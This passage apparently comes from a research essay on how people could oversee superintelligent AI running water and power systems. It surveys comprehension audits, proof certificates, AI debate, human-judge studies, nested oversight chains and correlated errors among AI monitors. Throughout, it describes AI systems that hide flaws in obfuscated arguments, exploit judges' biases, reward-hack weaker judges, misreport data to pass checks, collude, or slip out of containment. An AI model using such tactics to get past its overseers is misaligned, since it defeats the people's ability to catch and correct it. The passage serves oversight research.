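Overseers could at least find out how much they understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October 2026, proposes oral examinations for teams whose AI systems do much of their research. It quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying he "barely" looks at raw code anymore.

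Under the proposal, independent auditors with long-term access to an AI company choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. They study it first, then call in the people responsible with too little notice to cram. For up to about ninety minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. The team may use AI to find and display documents but not to produce answers. At least one team member must be able to answer each important question, and the auditors check whether the team already understood the work when they approved it.

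The team must thoroughly understand the design, the software and the process, and know the results well. It doesn't have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry generally understands. The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures can lead the company to suspend the unit's authority to release anything and to withdraw earlier releases.

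This measure works even when there are too many projects to check them all. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, however many projects there are. If 5 per cent would fail, it would take 90 audits. Random audits are very unlikely to find one harmful action in a million, but a general loss of understanding affects many decisions at once, so even a small sample should reveal it.

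Nuclear plant operators and pilots already have to pass examinations, although on machines whose principles people understand. Auditors could similarly test the oversight board on a decision such as last month's water order. Board members would have to explain, without the system's help, what assumptions about wells the forecast used and what would have happened after a cut of 15 per cent. The audit would work best for standing rules and emergency plans, which change slowly enough for people to learn them.

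It would be much harder to apply to the system's own reasoning. Under the proposal, teams don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, which is reasonable for a laboratory that can test the model before releasing it. But in the drought order, that explanation would include the reason for choosing 30 per cent. If the auditors didn't require it from the board, the board could pass by knowing all about pumps and rivers. Requiring it might make the board fail on every order that made a superintelligence worth having.

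The auditors also have to be able to recognise a good answer. If they learned about the order from the system's own account, they might pass a board that had memorised the same mistake. A city can't pause its water supply the way a company can pause a release, so a failed audit would need a different consequence, such as a return to last year's allocation rules until somebody understood the new ones. The audit could then limit how far the system's plans exceeded its overseers' understanding, but the city would lose whatever the better plans would have saved.

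### What better tools might not fix

Much of what the drought board doesn't know is probably hidden from it rather than too hard to understand. Any member would understand the silt, the assumption about wells and the minister's preference once told about them. Better tools for looking inside the system might well find such facts, including those that the system's explanations leave out.

AlphaZero's chess concepts are a harder case because they had no names and even a grandmaster couldn't read them off a list, but they were still partly teachable. A hydrologist might learn a few of a superintelligence's ideas about rivers in the same way, given good examples and enough time. But if the system formed new ideas faster than people could learn them, its overseers would keep falling behind, even though they could learn any one of those ideas.

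Some of the system's reasons may not break down into ideas small enough for people to hold in mind. The figure of 30 per cent might be the point at which a hundred thousand small effects on orchards, turbines and food prices balance. If the effects add up, an ordinary computer can check the sum. But if each depends on many of the others, and no shorter description exists, people could inspect every part and still be unable to say whether the overall decision was wise. The reasoning would then be incomprehensible to them, and better tools for inspecting it would only reveal more parts.

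Overseers may find it difficult even to tell which problem they have. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes get lists of words they can't make sense of. They don't know whether these are noise from the method, ideas with no one-word name, or real content they fail to recognise.

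## Can a weaker judge check a stronger mind's work?

Overseers who can't understand a system's reasoning may still be able to check its answers, just as they can check the factors of a very large number by multiplying them. For a few infrastructure decisions, a short proof can show that no better decision exists.

### A plan with a proof attached

Suppose a city needs 100 megawatts (MW) of electricity for the next hour. Plant A can supply up to 60 MW at a cost of 20 per megawatt-hour, and plant B can supply the rest at 50. The system that runs the grid proposes 60 MW from A and 40 MW from B, which costs 60 × 20 + 40 × 50 = 3,200. Anyone can see that this is the cheapest plan for two plants, but nobody could see it for a grid with thousands of plants and power lines, where comparing every possible plan would take far too long.

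So the system also supplies a certificate, in this case two prices: 50 for each megawatt of demand and 30 for each megawatt of A's limit. The overseers calculate 50 × 100 − 30 × 60 and get 3,200 again, which proves that no plan is cheaper. Any plan that takes *a* megawatts from A and *b* from B costs 20*a* + 50*b*, which equals 50(*a* + *b*) − 30*a*. The plan has to meet demand, so *a* + *b* is at least 100, and A can't exceed its limit, so *a* is at most 60. The cost therefore can't be lower than 50 × 100 − 30 × 60, or 3,200, which is what the proposed plan costs.

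The overseers only have to confirm that, for each plant, the demand price minus the price on the plant's limit is no higher than what the plant costs to run. They don't need to trust the system or know how it found the plan or the prices. Any prices that pass this test give a lower bound on the cost of every possible plan. Badly chosen prices give a bound that is too low. For example, prices of 45 and 25 would give a bound of only 3,000. A mistaken or dishonest system could therefore fail to prove that its plan is the cheapest, but it could never produce a valid proof for a plan that isn't. An ordinary computer could do these sums almost instantly, even for a large grid.

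Mathematicians call this linear programming duality, and when costs and limits are simple sums, the best floor equals the cost of the cheapest plan. Many real power stations cost money to start and can't run at very low output, so the best available floor may be somewhat below that cost. The floor is still useful, because if it is 3,150 and a plan costs 3,200, nobody could save more than 50.

The certificate can't show that the data are true. If A could really supply 70 MW, the cheapest plan would cost 2,900, but the sums for the 3,200 plan would still match. A system that favoured B's owner could therefore pass the check just by misreporting A's limit. The certificate also can't show that cost was the right thing to minimise, since plant A might take its cooling water from a river in drought.

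### Questions a bluffer can't keep answering

Many true claims have no short proof, but a judge may be able to check them by asking questions. In an interactive proof, a judge with little computing power questions a powerful, untrusted prover and picks the questions at random so that a dishonest prover can't prepare for them.

Suppose the system claims that two water samples differ in a way no laboratory can detect. A technician secretly tosses a coin to choose a sample, pours a glass from it, and asks the system which sample the water came from. If the samples are identical, the system can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. If it gets all 20 right, the technician can be nearly certain that the samples differ without knowing how, which is encouraging for anyone worried about incomprehensible reasoning.

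Interactive proofs can settle surprisingly hard questions, but only if the questions are first put in exact mathematical form. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a related method for arguments in ordinary language. Two equally capable AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a less capable judge, and training rewards each system only for winning. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

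For example, suppose one system claims that yesterday's readings from a billion electricity meters add up to a certain total, and its opponent says the total is wrong. The first system has to give a subtotal for each half of the meters. If the total is false, at least one subtotal must be false too, so the opponent picks that half and the first system splits it again. After 30 rounds, the judge has checked 30 additions and only has to read the one meter that is left. If the total is true, the first system can give true subtotals every time, and the opponent can't expose an error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar dispute about a large piece of software. The dispute narrows until the judge only has to look up which version of a component a company is using.

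A judge working alone in a reasonable time can check answers that come with a short proof. Problems with such answers form a class called NP. Irving and colleagues proved that if the same judge watches a debate in which both sides play perfectly, the judge can decide every question in a class called PSPACE. This class covers whatever a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it took an astronomical time, such as who would win from a given position in many board games. Nearly all computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, although nobody has proved it.

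Perfect play is a strong assumption. The debaters need unlimited computing power to find any flaw that exists, and they must compete without secretly cooperating. The question has to break down into steps, and the judge has to be right about the last one. Debate also needs an opponent as capable as the system, so a planet run by one superintelligence would need a second one to argue with it.

### Flaws that nobody can find

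Real debaters can't search forever, and a dishonest one can take advantage of this. Beth Barnes described the problem, known as obfuscated arguments, in 2020, after it had come up in debate experiments. Her example uses a very large number that is the product of two primes. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and says that none of these contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that a factor exists. But finding it could take longer than anyone has, and some widely used encryption relies on this difficulty. The honest debater can only guess which range contains a factor, and will probably guess wrong, so the judge will side with the dishonest debater.

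An infrastructure system could do the same thing with the drought order. It might claim that the order will ruin no farm and support the claim with 10,000 forecasts, one for each farm. Its opponent may know from past droughts that a cut of this size always ruins a few farms, but not which ones. Any single forecast the opponent challenges will probably be correct.

In prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks its claim into a few subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns more the further off the estimate was. The two repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a human judges the last one.

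Suppose the prover has hidden one false subclaim among ten, and neither side can tell which it is. The estimator gives each a one in ten chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only about a tenth. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about a hundredth. The prover gains almost nothing by hiding flaws, so training should teach it to stop. In the farm example, the opponent could say that a few of the 10,000 forecasts are wrong without having to identify them.

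Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can compete with the prover using comparable computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only if it can answer every subquestion that comes up and its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. They measure stability with a number, ρ. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong.

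If two-thirds of the studies of a drug support it, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4, because many studies would have to be faulty to overturn the majority. An argument that fails if any one of its 100 links fails has a ρ of 100, so a 1 per cent doubt about each link could mean that the conclusion is certainly wrong. Stability also affects how much training is needed, because the number of debates required before the system learns anything useful grows roughly as ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds. With five rounds, the system needs about a thousand debates when ρ is 4 and ten billion when it is 100.

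If an honest prover has only a fragile argument, the judge will reject it, because the method can't distinguish fragile true arguments from fragile false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this erring on the side of safety. That is fair when deciding whether to reward a system in training, but rejecting a correct argument for urgently opening a dam's floodgates could drown people. Requiring stable arguments would also limit what the drought board could learn. "Farms can't safely lose half their water" may rest on plenty of independent evidence, while "30 per cent is better than 28" probably depends on small differences in many estimates. A debate might therefore show that an order is badly wrong but be unable to confirm the exact figure.

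The guarantee also holds only on average. Training should lead the system to answer nearly all questions correctly, but the judge can still be wrong about any particular one. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong, and three of the six authors found and fixed the mistake. Even specialists can miss an error in an argument only a few pages long and written for people to read.

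### How well do people judge?

The theory assumes that the judge gets the last step right, and researchers have tested this with real judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Their accuracy rose with more persuasive debaters but fell with stronger consultants. Debate may have helped partly because debaters quoted evidence that the judge lacked. Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges on a wide range of tasks, including mathematics and coding tasks in which nothing was hidden from the judge. Debate still generally beat consultancy, but it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

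In these consultancy tests the adviser was wrong half the time, so people who trusted it did badly. An infrastructure system would presumably be right far more often, which creates a different problem. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied advisers that were right three times out of four. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always correct. In their first study, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent after talking to the AI. The AI alone scored 75 per cent, so they would have done better by always agreeing with it. Seeing arguments for both answers didn't improve accuracy overall, but it did help in the cases that matter for oversight, where the AI was wrong.

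The second study gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. The half who also received a list of points to check, written by the same AI, scored 73 per cent, and the rest scored 74. People became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong, apparently because they took each confirmed detail as support for the whole answer. A separate group of ten people who never saw the AI's answers also scored 73 per cent, and the best two of them beat all 106 freelancers. Ten people is a very small group, but the result suggests that a board should form its own view before it reads the system's recommendation.

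The newest human test is more favourable to debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical topics. They had about half of the judges start with a mistaken belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite answers in three turns of up to 100 words each.

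| What the human judges experienced | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing for one answer | 51% | 49% |
| A debate, judged alone | 41% | 58% |
| A debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

The improvement from debate was statistically significant and is good evidence that hearing both sides helps people abandon a mistaken belief. But 58 per cent is a low score on questions with two possible answers. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, who could plausibly score that by guessing. Voting helped, but discussing the question after the debate added nothing, so the drought board might do well to vote before discussing.

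Debaters can also learn to exploit a judge's cognitive biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), some debates included a debater who exploited a bias such as the tendency to find longer arguments more convincing. Of the 188 judges who didn't base their ruling on inconsistencies, 119 sided with that debater. Of the eight who did, only two sided with that debater, but eight judges are too few to support a firm conclusion. Judges who alluded to a bias in their comments chose the debater exploiting it about as often as other judges did. A warning about manipulation may therefore be less useful to a board than practice in spotting contradictions.

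### When training teaches a system to fool its judge

A judge's occasional errors do limited harm in a single decision. They can be much more serious in training, where the system is rewarded for answers the judge accepts, so wrong answers that get past the judge are gradually reinforced. Researchers call this reward hacking. Wen and colleagues showed that training on human approval can encourage convincing answers that contain factual errors.

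In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. They kept the correct answers out of training so that they could see when the judge was being fooled. With the judge alone, the model's rewards kept rising while its real accuracy peaked and then fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge ruled, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent instead of 72.6. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent.

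The later decline matters more than the small gain of two points, because people who lacked the correct answers couldn't tell when to stop training. Nobody knows the correct answer for the best way to run a planet's water supply. In early trials without a word limit, the critic learned to write very long critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a short critique may leave out something the judge needs.

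Whether a critic helps also depends on the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker AI judge on programming and logic puzzles. Adding a critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in three pairings and made no real difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. It didn't help when the judge merely summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing beyond a single critique. With only five pairings tested, these conditions are more of a promising hypothesis than a rule.

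For a human board, the lesson would be to ask the critic for claims the board can test. Members can send an inspector to check whether "these 40 farms have no wells", but "the forecast is too optimistic" is too vague to act on. Replacing the human board with AI judges looks riskier, at least with small models. In the study by Carro and colleagues, watching a debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 per cent but cut that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72 to 48 per cent.

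### Students who outperform their teachers

Weak-to-strong generalization is the idea that a strong system might learn the right behaviour from a weak teacher without copying the teacher's mistakes. It would partly replace checking, since people would train the system on cases they can judge and hope that it behaves well in the rest. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by training stronger models on labels produced by weaker ones. The stronger models generally outperformed their teachers. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level after learning from a model about as capable as GPT-2, using a training method that reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers.

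This can work because the strong model already has some grasp of the task, and the labels mainly indicate what people want from it. A pupil who understands multiplication can ignore a teacher's occasional slip. But if the teacher makes the same mistake every time, the pupil may conclude that the mistake is what the teacher wants. People judging a superintelligence's plans would probably make repeated errors like this, because they would consistently approve whatever looked good to them. The "human simulator", which tells people what they would believe anyway, presents the same difficulty.

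Results since then support the idea but also show its limits. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge could solve only about 67 per cent of the mathematics problems, yet the model it trained reached nearly 73 per cent even without a critic. The model then got worse as it learned to exploit the judge's errors. The method therefore seems to work for a while when the capability gap is modest and a researcher can look up the right answer. Nobody has shown that it works on tasks where no person knows the answer.

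### What narrow experts can still measure

Experts who can't solve a problem can often rule out a wrong answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to turn such partial knowledge into a score. Suppose the system diagnoses faults in a water network by choosing among four possible causes. For each fault, the overseers pick one cause at random and ask the relevant specialist whether it is to blame. A pump engineer may be able to rule out the pumps without knowing the actual cause.

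If the system avoids the cause that the specialist has ruled out in a share *q* of these cases, its accuracy with four options is about 3*q* − 2. A system that avoids it 90 per cent of the time is therefore right only about 70 per cent of the time, because it can avoid one wrong answer and still choose another. At that accuracy, the overseers would need nearly four times as many cases for an equally precise estimate as they would if they knew the true causes. The extra cases are worth collecting when no single expert can check the system. The method doesn't show which diagnoses were wrong, and it assumes that the true cause is among the options.

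Weak overseers can also limit how often a system does harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes a method in which several weak overseers score each proposed action by how far it departs from a safe default. The system is penalized for departing from the default, and the penalty rises after every bad outcome and falls slowly after good ones. Over time this holds the rate of bad outcomes to a chosen target, even if the overseers don't understand the system. But the method only works if someone observes bad outcomes promptly and a safe default exists. Infrastructure may not meet either condition, since a bad decision might cause a valve to fail ten years later, and doing nothing might leave a city without water.

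### Which infrastructure decisions can people check?

The dispatch certificate isn't the only one of its kind. Suppose the system says that a city can't receive more than 500 million litres of water a day. It can prove this by listing a few pipes that every route from the reservoirs has to use and whose capacities add up to 500 million litres. An engineer with a map can check the claim in an afternoon. But decisions differ greatly in how much of them people can check this way:

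| Decision | What people could check | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Which power stations run in the next hour | Prices that prove no plan is much cheaper | Whether the reported costs and limits are true |
| Whether a city can get more water | A set of pipes that limits the flow | The real condition of the pipes |
| A railway timetable | That no two trains need the same track at once | Whether a much better timetable exists |
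| The drought order | Whether a smaller cut could meet the stated needs | The forecast behind those needs |
| A new dam | Its strength and its cost | Rainfall and demand in 40 years |
| Whether to favour the city or the valley | The facts that each side relies on | The choice itself |

Part of the drought order is easy to check. Suppose farms normally use 1,000 million litres a day, the city and the power station are 300 million short, and other sources can provide at most 50 million. Cutting farm use by 15 per cent would free only 150 million, leaving them 100 million short. The board can see that 15 per cent isn't enough without understanding how the system thinks. But this conclusion depends on the 300 million shortage, which comes from a six-week forecast of heat and rain.

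People can soon learn how far to trust forecasts for a few weeks ahead by checking past ones against what happened. Long-range forecasts are much harder to check with any method in this section. Two AI systems could debate the valley's future and narrow their disagreement to a single number, such as rainfall in 2040, but the judge can't look that number up. Debate lets people check a huge argument by checking its last step, so it loses most of its value when that step is a guess about the distant future. The overseers could still ask how much worse a plan would work if the guess were wrong, and prefer plans that would still work. A system can calculate that for any rainfall the overseers name.

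Disputes over values are even harder to judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, which had no correct answers, so nobody could measure the judges' accuracy. If one AI argued for the city and another for the valley, the debate might well bring out facts that a board would otherwise miss. But a verdict for the city would only show which case the judge preferred, and the farmers could reasonably object that they never agreed to let a debate decide.

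## Can other AI systems do the overseeing?

People have too little time to review the system's actions or to step in during an emergency. Other machines could keep up, so most proposals for overseeing a superintelligence eventually rely on AI as a monitor, a critic or an opponent in a debate. Organisations may also come to rely on AI oversight without planning to, as the software company did when it had more code than its people could review.

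If the drought board appoints an AI monitor to check the system's orders, someone has to vouch for the monitor. A monitor simple enough for engineers to understand may miss bad orders, while one capable enough to catch them may be as hard to understand as the system itself. A second monitor could check the first, but someone would have to vouch for the second too.

This regress doesn't affect every job. Any competent engineer can vouch for a short program that compares valve positions with fixed limits or checks the prices attached to a power plan. The regress becomes a problem when the overseer has to judge whether a plan is wise. One answer is a chain in which people vet a modest AI system, which vets a somewhat stronger one, and so on. Another is a group of systems that would expose one another's failures, even though nobody trusts any one of them.

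### A chain of overseers

Researchers call the chain nested oversight. OpenAI's 2023 plan for controlling superintelligence similarly included an AI researcher of roughly human ability that would help people evaluate more capable systems.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often such a chain would hold. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it, and they rate both players with Elo scores, which chess players use to compare strength. If the overseer's rating at the game is O and the system's is S, the overseer wins with probability

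1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400)).

The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal, and one game in 11 when it is 400 points behind.

Engels and colleagues assume that as general ability increases, skill at a particular game stays flat at first, then rises in a straight line, then levels off. Extra ability doesn't help below some minimum, so a slightly brighter toddler still can't play chess. Skill levels off once a player has nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. A simple counting game showed roughly this pattern. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

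They then had AI models play four games that resemble oversight, fitted lines to the results, and calculated how often the best possible chain would succeed if the final system were 400 points above the first overseer in general ability:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player in a group is secretly an opponent | 13.5% |
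| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a hidden fault | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system contained in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge could score 50 per cent by tossing a coin. In the other games, a random player would almost never win. All of these figures fall far short of engineering standards. Engels and colleagues note that the United States requires a nuclear reactor's risk of core damage to stay below one in 10,000 a year.

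The percentages are rough extrapolations. The 14 models had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, so no two were 400 points apart, and all dated from early 2025 or before. Engels and colleagues add that their games are simplified, that they told models to misbehave instead of training them to, and that they played only single steps, whereas errors in a real chain might compound. They also say that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out.

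How skill changed with general ability is probably more informative. In Debate, Mafia and Wargames, overseers gained more from general ability than their opponents did. In Backdoor Code the opponents gained more, although stronger models just produced working faults more often and didn't hide them any better. So oversight doesn't have to get harder as both sides become more capable, and designers can to some extent choose a game that favours the overseer. For example, they could require the system to attach a checkable proof to every power plan.

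### When a chain helps

The model is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point to either side's skill at the task, and the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. A chain of n equal steps then has each overseer facing a system 400/n points more able than itself. Every step has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is the product of the chances for the steps. If the final system leads the first overseer by D points at the task itself, that product is

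[1 + 10^((D − 400 + 400/n)/400)]^(−n).

| Steps | First overseer equals the final system at the task (D = 0) | First overseer is 400 points behind at the task (D = 400) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 52.0% | 1.7% |

When D is 0, the first overseer matches the final system at the task despite having 400 points less general ability. Overseeing must therefore be the easier job, since an overseer with the same general ability as its opponent would be 400 points ahead. With two steps, each overseer has 200 points less general ability than the system it oversees, which leaves it 200 points ahead at the task and gives it a 76 per cent chance of winning. The chance that both overseers win is 57.7 per cent. With four steps, each overseer's chance rises to 85 per cent, but the chance that all four win falls to 52 per cent.

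When D is 400, neither side has the easier job, so the more able side has the advantage, and in a chain that is always the overseen system. Shorter steps bring each overseer's chance of success closer to 50 per cent but never above it, so a chain of ten steps would succeed less than once in a thousand attempts. A chain can therefore help only if each overseer's job is easier than the overseen system's by enough to make up for the extra steps.

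Some infrastructure tasks meet this condition. Checking a proof that a power plan is nearly the cheapest possible is far easier than finding the plan, so a chain of increasingly capable checkers might work well there, though it may not be needed. For the drought order, a chain might make matters worse. The overseer would have to consider everything that could go wrong in the valley, and could approve a bad plan by overlooking a single harm.

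The chain would also have to hold each time operators replaced the system with a newer version. If a single failure meant losing control permanently, a chain that held 99 per cent of the time would have an even chance of failing within 69 versions. One that held 57.7 per cent of the time would have only a one-in-three chance of lasting through two.

### Do AI overseers make the same mistakes?

Adding overseers side by side, instead of in a chain, helps only if they miss different things. Suppose two monitors each miss 8 per cent of bad orders. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.64 per cent of bad orders, or about one in 156. If their mistakes have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 for independent mistakes and 1 for identical ones, the chance that both miss a bad order is 0.08² + ρ × 0.08 × 0.92. At a correlation of 0.56, both miss about one bad order in 21.

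*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured that correlation in real AI models by asking them to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from competing companies and were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

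Earlier work found the same tendency in weaker models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If the trend continues, the AI systems most able to check a superintelligence would also be the most likely to make the same mistakes.

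A larger panel doesn't help much. A panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ carries about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. This number can't exceed 1/ρ however large the panel is, so the limit is about 1.8 when ρ is 0.56. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 people as correct. The nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72 per cent of the time, barely better than the best single judge, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with an expected number of less than one for independent judges. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the loss.

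A flawed answer key could explain part of these results, since every good judge would then appear to be wrong on the same questions. Random errors in the key hardly changed the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured for ten weaker models, but they could matter more for judges that are rarely wrong. In Kohli's test, a judge could also be marked wrong about a sentence that people disagree on. Still, shared errors appear in several kinds of task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This is worrying for the drought order, whose merit depends on a forecast, because three AI forecasters that agreed would be only slightly better evidence than one.

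Shared mistakes also bias an overseer in favour of systems like itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without a key. One judge, from the Qwen family, passed 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. Across all the judges, similar models got higher marks even after allowing for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that a judge that uses its own answers as the key overrates weaker models and underrates stronger ones, because it marks shared mistakes as correct and rejects correct answers to questions it got wrong itself. In a chain where each overseer judges a stronger system, an overseer that worked this way would approve the mistakes it shared with that system and reject some plans that were better than its own.

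The best remedy so far is to mix very different models. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small ones that anyone can download. Adding five small models to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three best judges alone. It might therefore make sense to let weak but different models raise objections without giving them an equal vote. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) argues that what matters is which monitors can fail together, and finds that published designs rarely account for this.

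### Many services instead of one manager

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questions whether anyone needs a single superintelligent system. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposes a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, that could together do anything a superintelligence could. His later essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* divides large projects into four roles. Competing models propose and criticise plans. People choose a plan with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps. Other systems monitor budgets, milestones and compliance, and report to people.

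For the drought, several models would draft orders and others would look for farms that each order might ruin. The board would choose one, separate programs would operate the gates, and a different system would track the flows. No component would both write an order and report on its results. This would be a real improvement over a board getting its readings, forecast and alternatives from the same source. Choosing would still be difficult because the board couldn't fully understand the plans or fully check the models criticizing them.

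The usual objection is that the services might collude to hide something from people. Drexler replies that collusion depends on conditions that designers control. It is harder when there are many systems with different histories and opposing goals, when they can't communicate freely or deal with each other repeatedly while seeing what the others do, and when a single defector can expose it. Since useful systems can have these protective features, he concludes that people could get trustworthy answers from superintelligent systems that they don't trust individually.

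Drexler's argument about collusion works well for auditors, because the board could send each order to a dozen critics that have no memory of earlier orders, can't contact one another and are rewarded for finding faults. It is weaker for debate, where collusion takes only one agreement between two systems and the theory assumes that they don't cooperate. It is weaker still for the services that run the equipment, because it concerns systems that answer separate questions, while the water and power services would deal with each other every day, see the results and need to exchange a great deal of information. Studies of shared errors also suggest that diversity is harder to obtain than Drexler assumes, and oversight can fail without any collusion if all the systems overlook the same problem.

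Nobody has tested any of this on superintelligent systems. The argument rests on elementary game theory, which can show what makes collusion fragile but not how fragile it would be. Drexler himself writes that dividing the work reduces the problem of control without solving it, and that researchers need to study how to keep a collection of services from starting to behave like a single agent.

### Would coordination recreate the single system?

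Dividing infrastructure among separate services would make several kinds of oversight easier. Engineers could test a service that only runs reservoirs against past droughts, and replace it without touching the railways. Each service would keep its own records, so the water company could notice when the power company's account of a shortage didn't match river levels. A failure would also be less likely to affect everything at once. But if every service ran on copies of the same model, much of this protection would be lost.

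Splitting the system into separate services would make joint decisions worse. The services could weigh farm water against a blackout somewhere else only if something connected them. If a coordinator collected all the data and sent each service binding instructions, it would again be a single system running everything, and people would have the same difficulty judging its instructions.

The services could coordinate more loosely by exchanging only offers that people can read. Suppose the power service offers 40 for each extra million litres of cooling water, and the farm service asks 60. No water moves until the heat gets worse and the power service raises its offer to 80. The board could see why the water moved, cap how much could move in a week, and ask an independent engineer whether 80 was a plausible price. It still might not understand how the power service arrived at 80. Prices would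 also favour whichever users could pay, so the board would have to decide separately what the valley is owed. Some joint plans can't be reduced to a few prices, such as timing a dam release to suit several towns and power stations downstream.

Failures can also arise between services that each work as intended, much as each disconnection in the Iberian blackout led to more. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that an organisation may see everything its own agents do and still miss the wider pattern they are part of. It calls for shared oversight that covers all the agents and compulsory sharing of incident reports. The law is not ready for such failures. Blycha and colleagues ask who is in command when agents conflict, and who answers for agents from different organisations that cooperate unlawfully, for example by fixing prices. A water service and a power service might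 both find it easier to meet their targets if neither reported a shortage promptly, even if nobody designed them to cooperate.

Something would therefore have to watch the whole network, and only a machine could do that fast enough. It wouldn't have to be as capable as a system that planned everything, because noticing that reservoirs are falling in six regions at once is much easier than deciding how to share the water. It could also have narrow powers, such as raising an alarm and holding the services to limits that people had set in advance. The board would still need some reason to trust this monitor and its limits. A second AI system's approval wouldn't be enough, because the board would then need a reason to trust that system too.

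## Can safe limits be proved without understanding the system?

Engineers can sometimes guarantee that a machine will stay within a limit without knowing how its controller makes decisions. The guarantee depends on a short program and some arithmetic, which people can check without relying on another AI system.

### A tank with a backup valve

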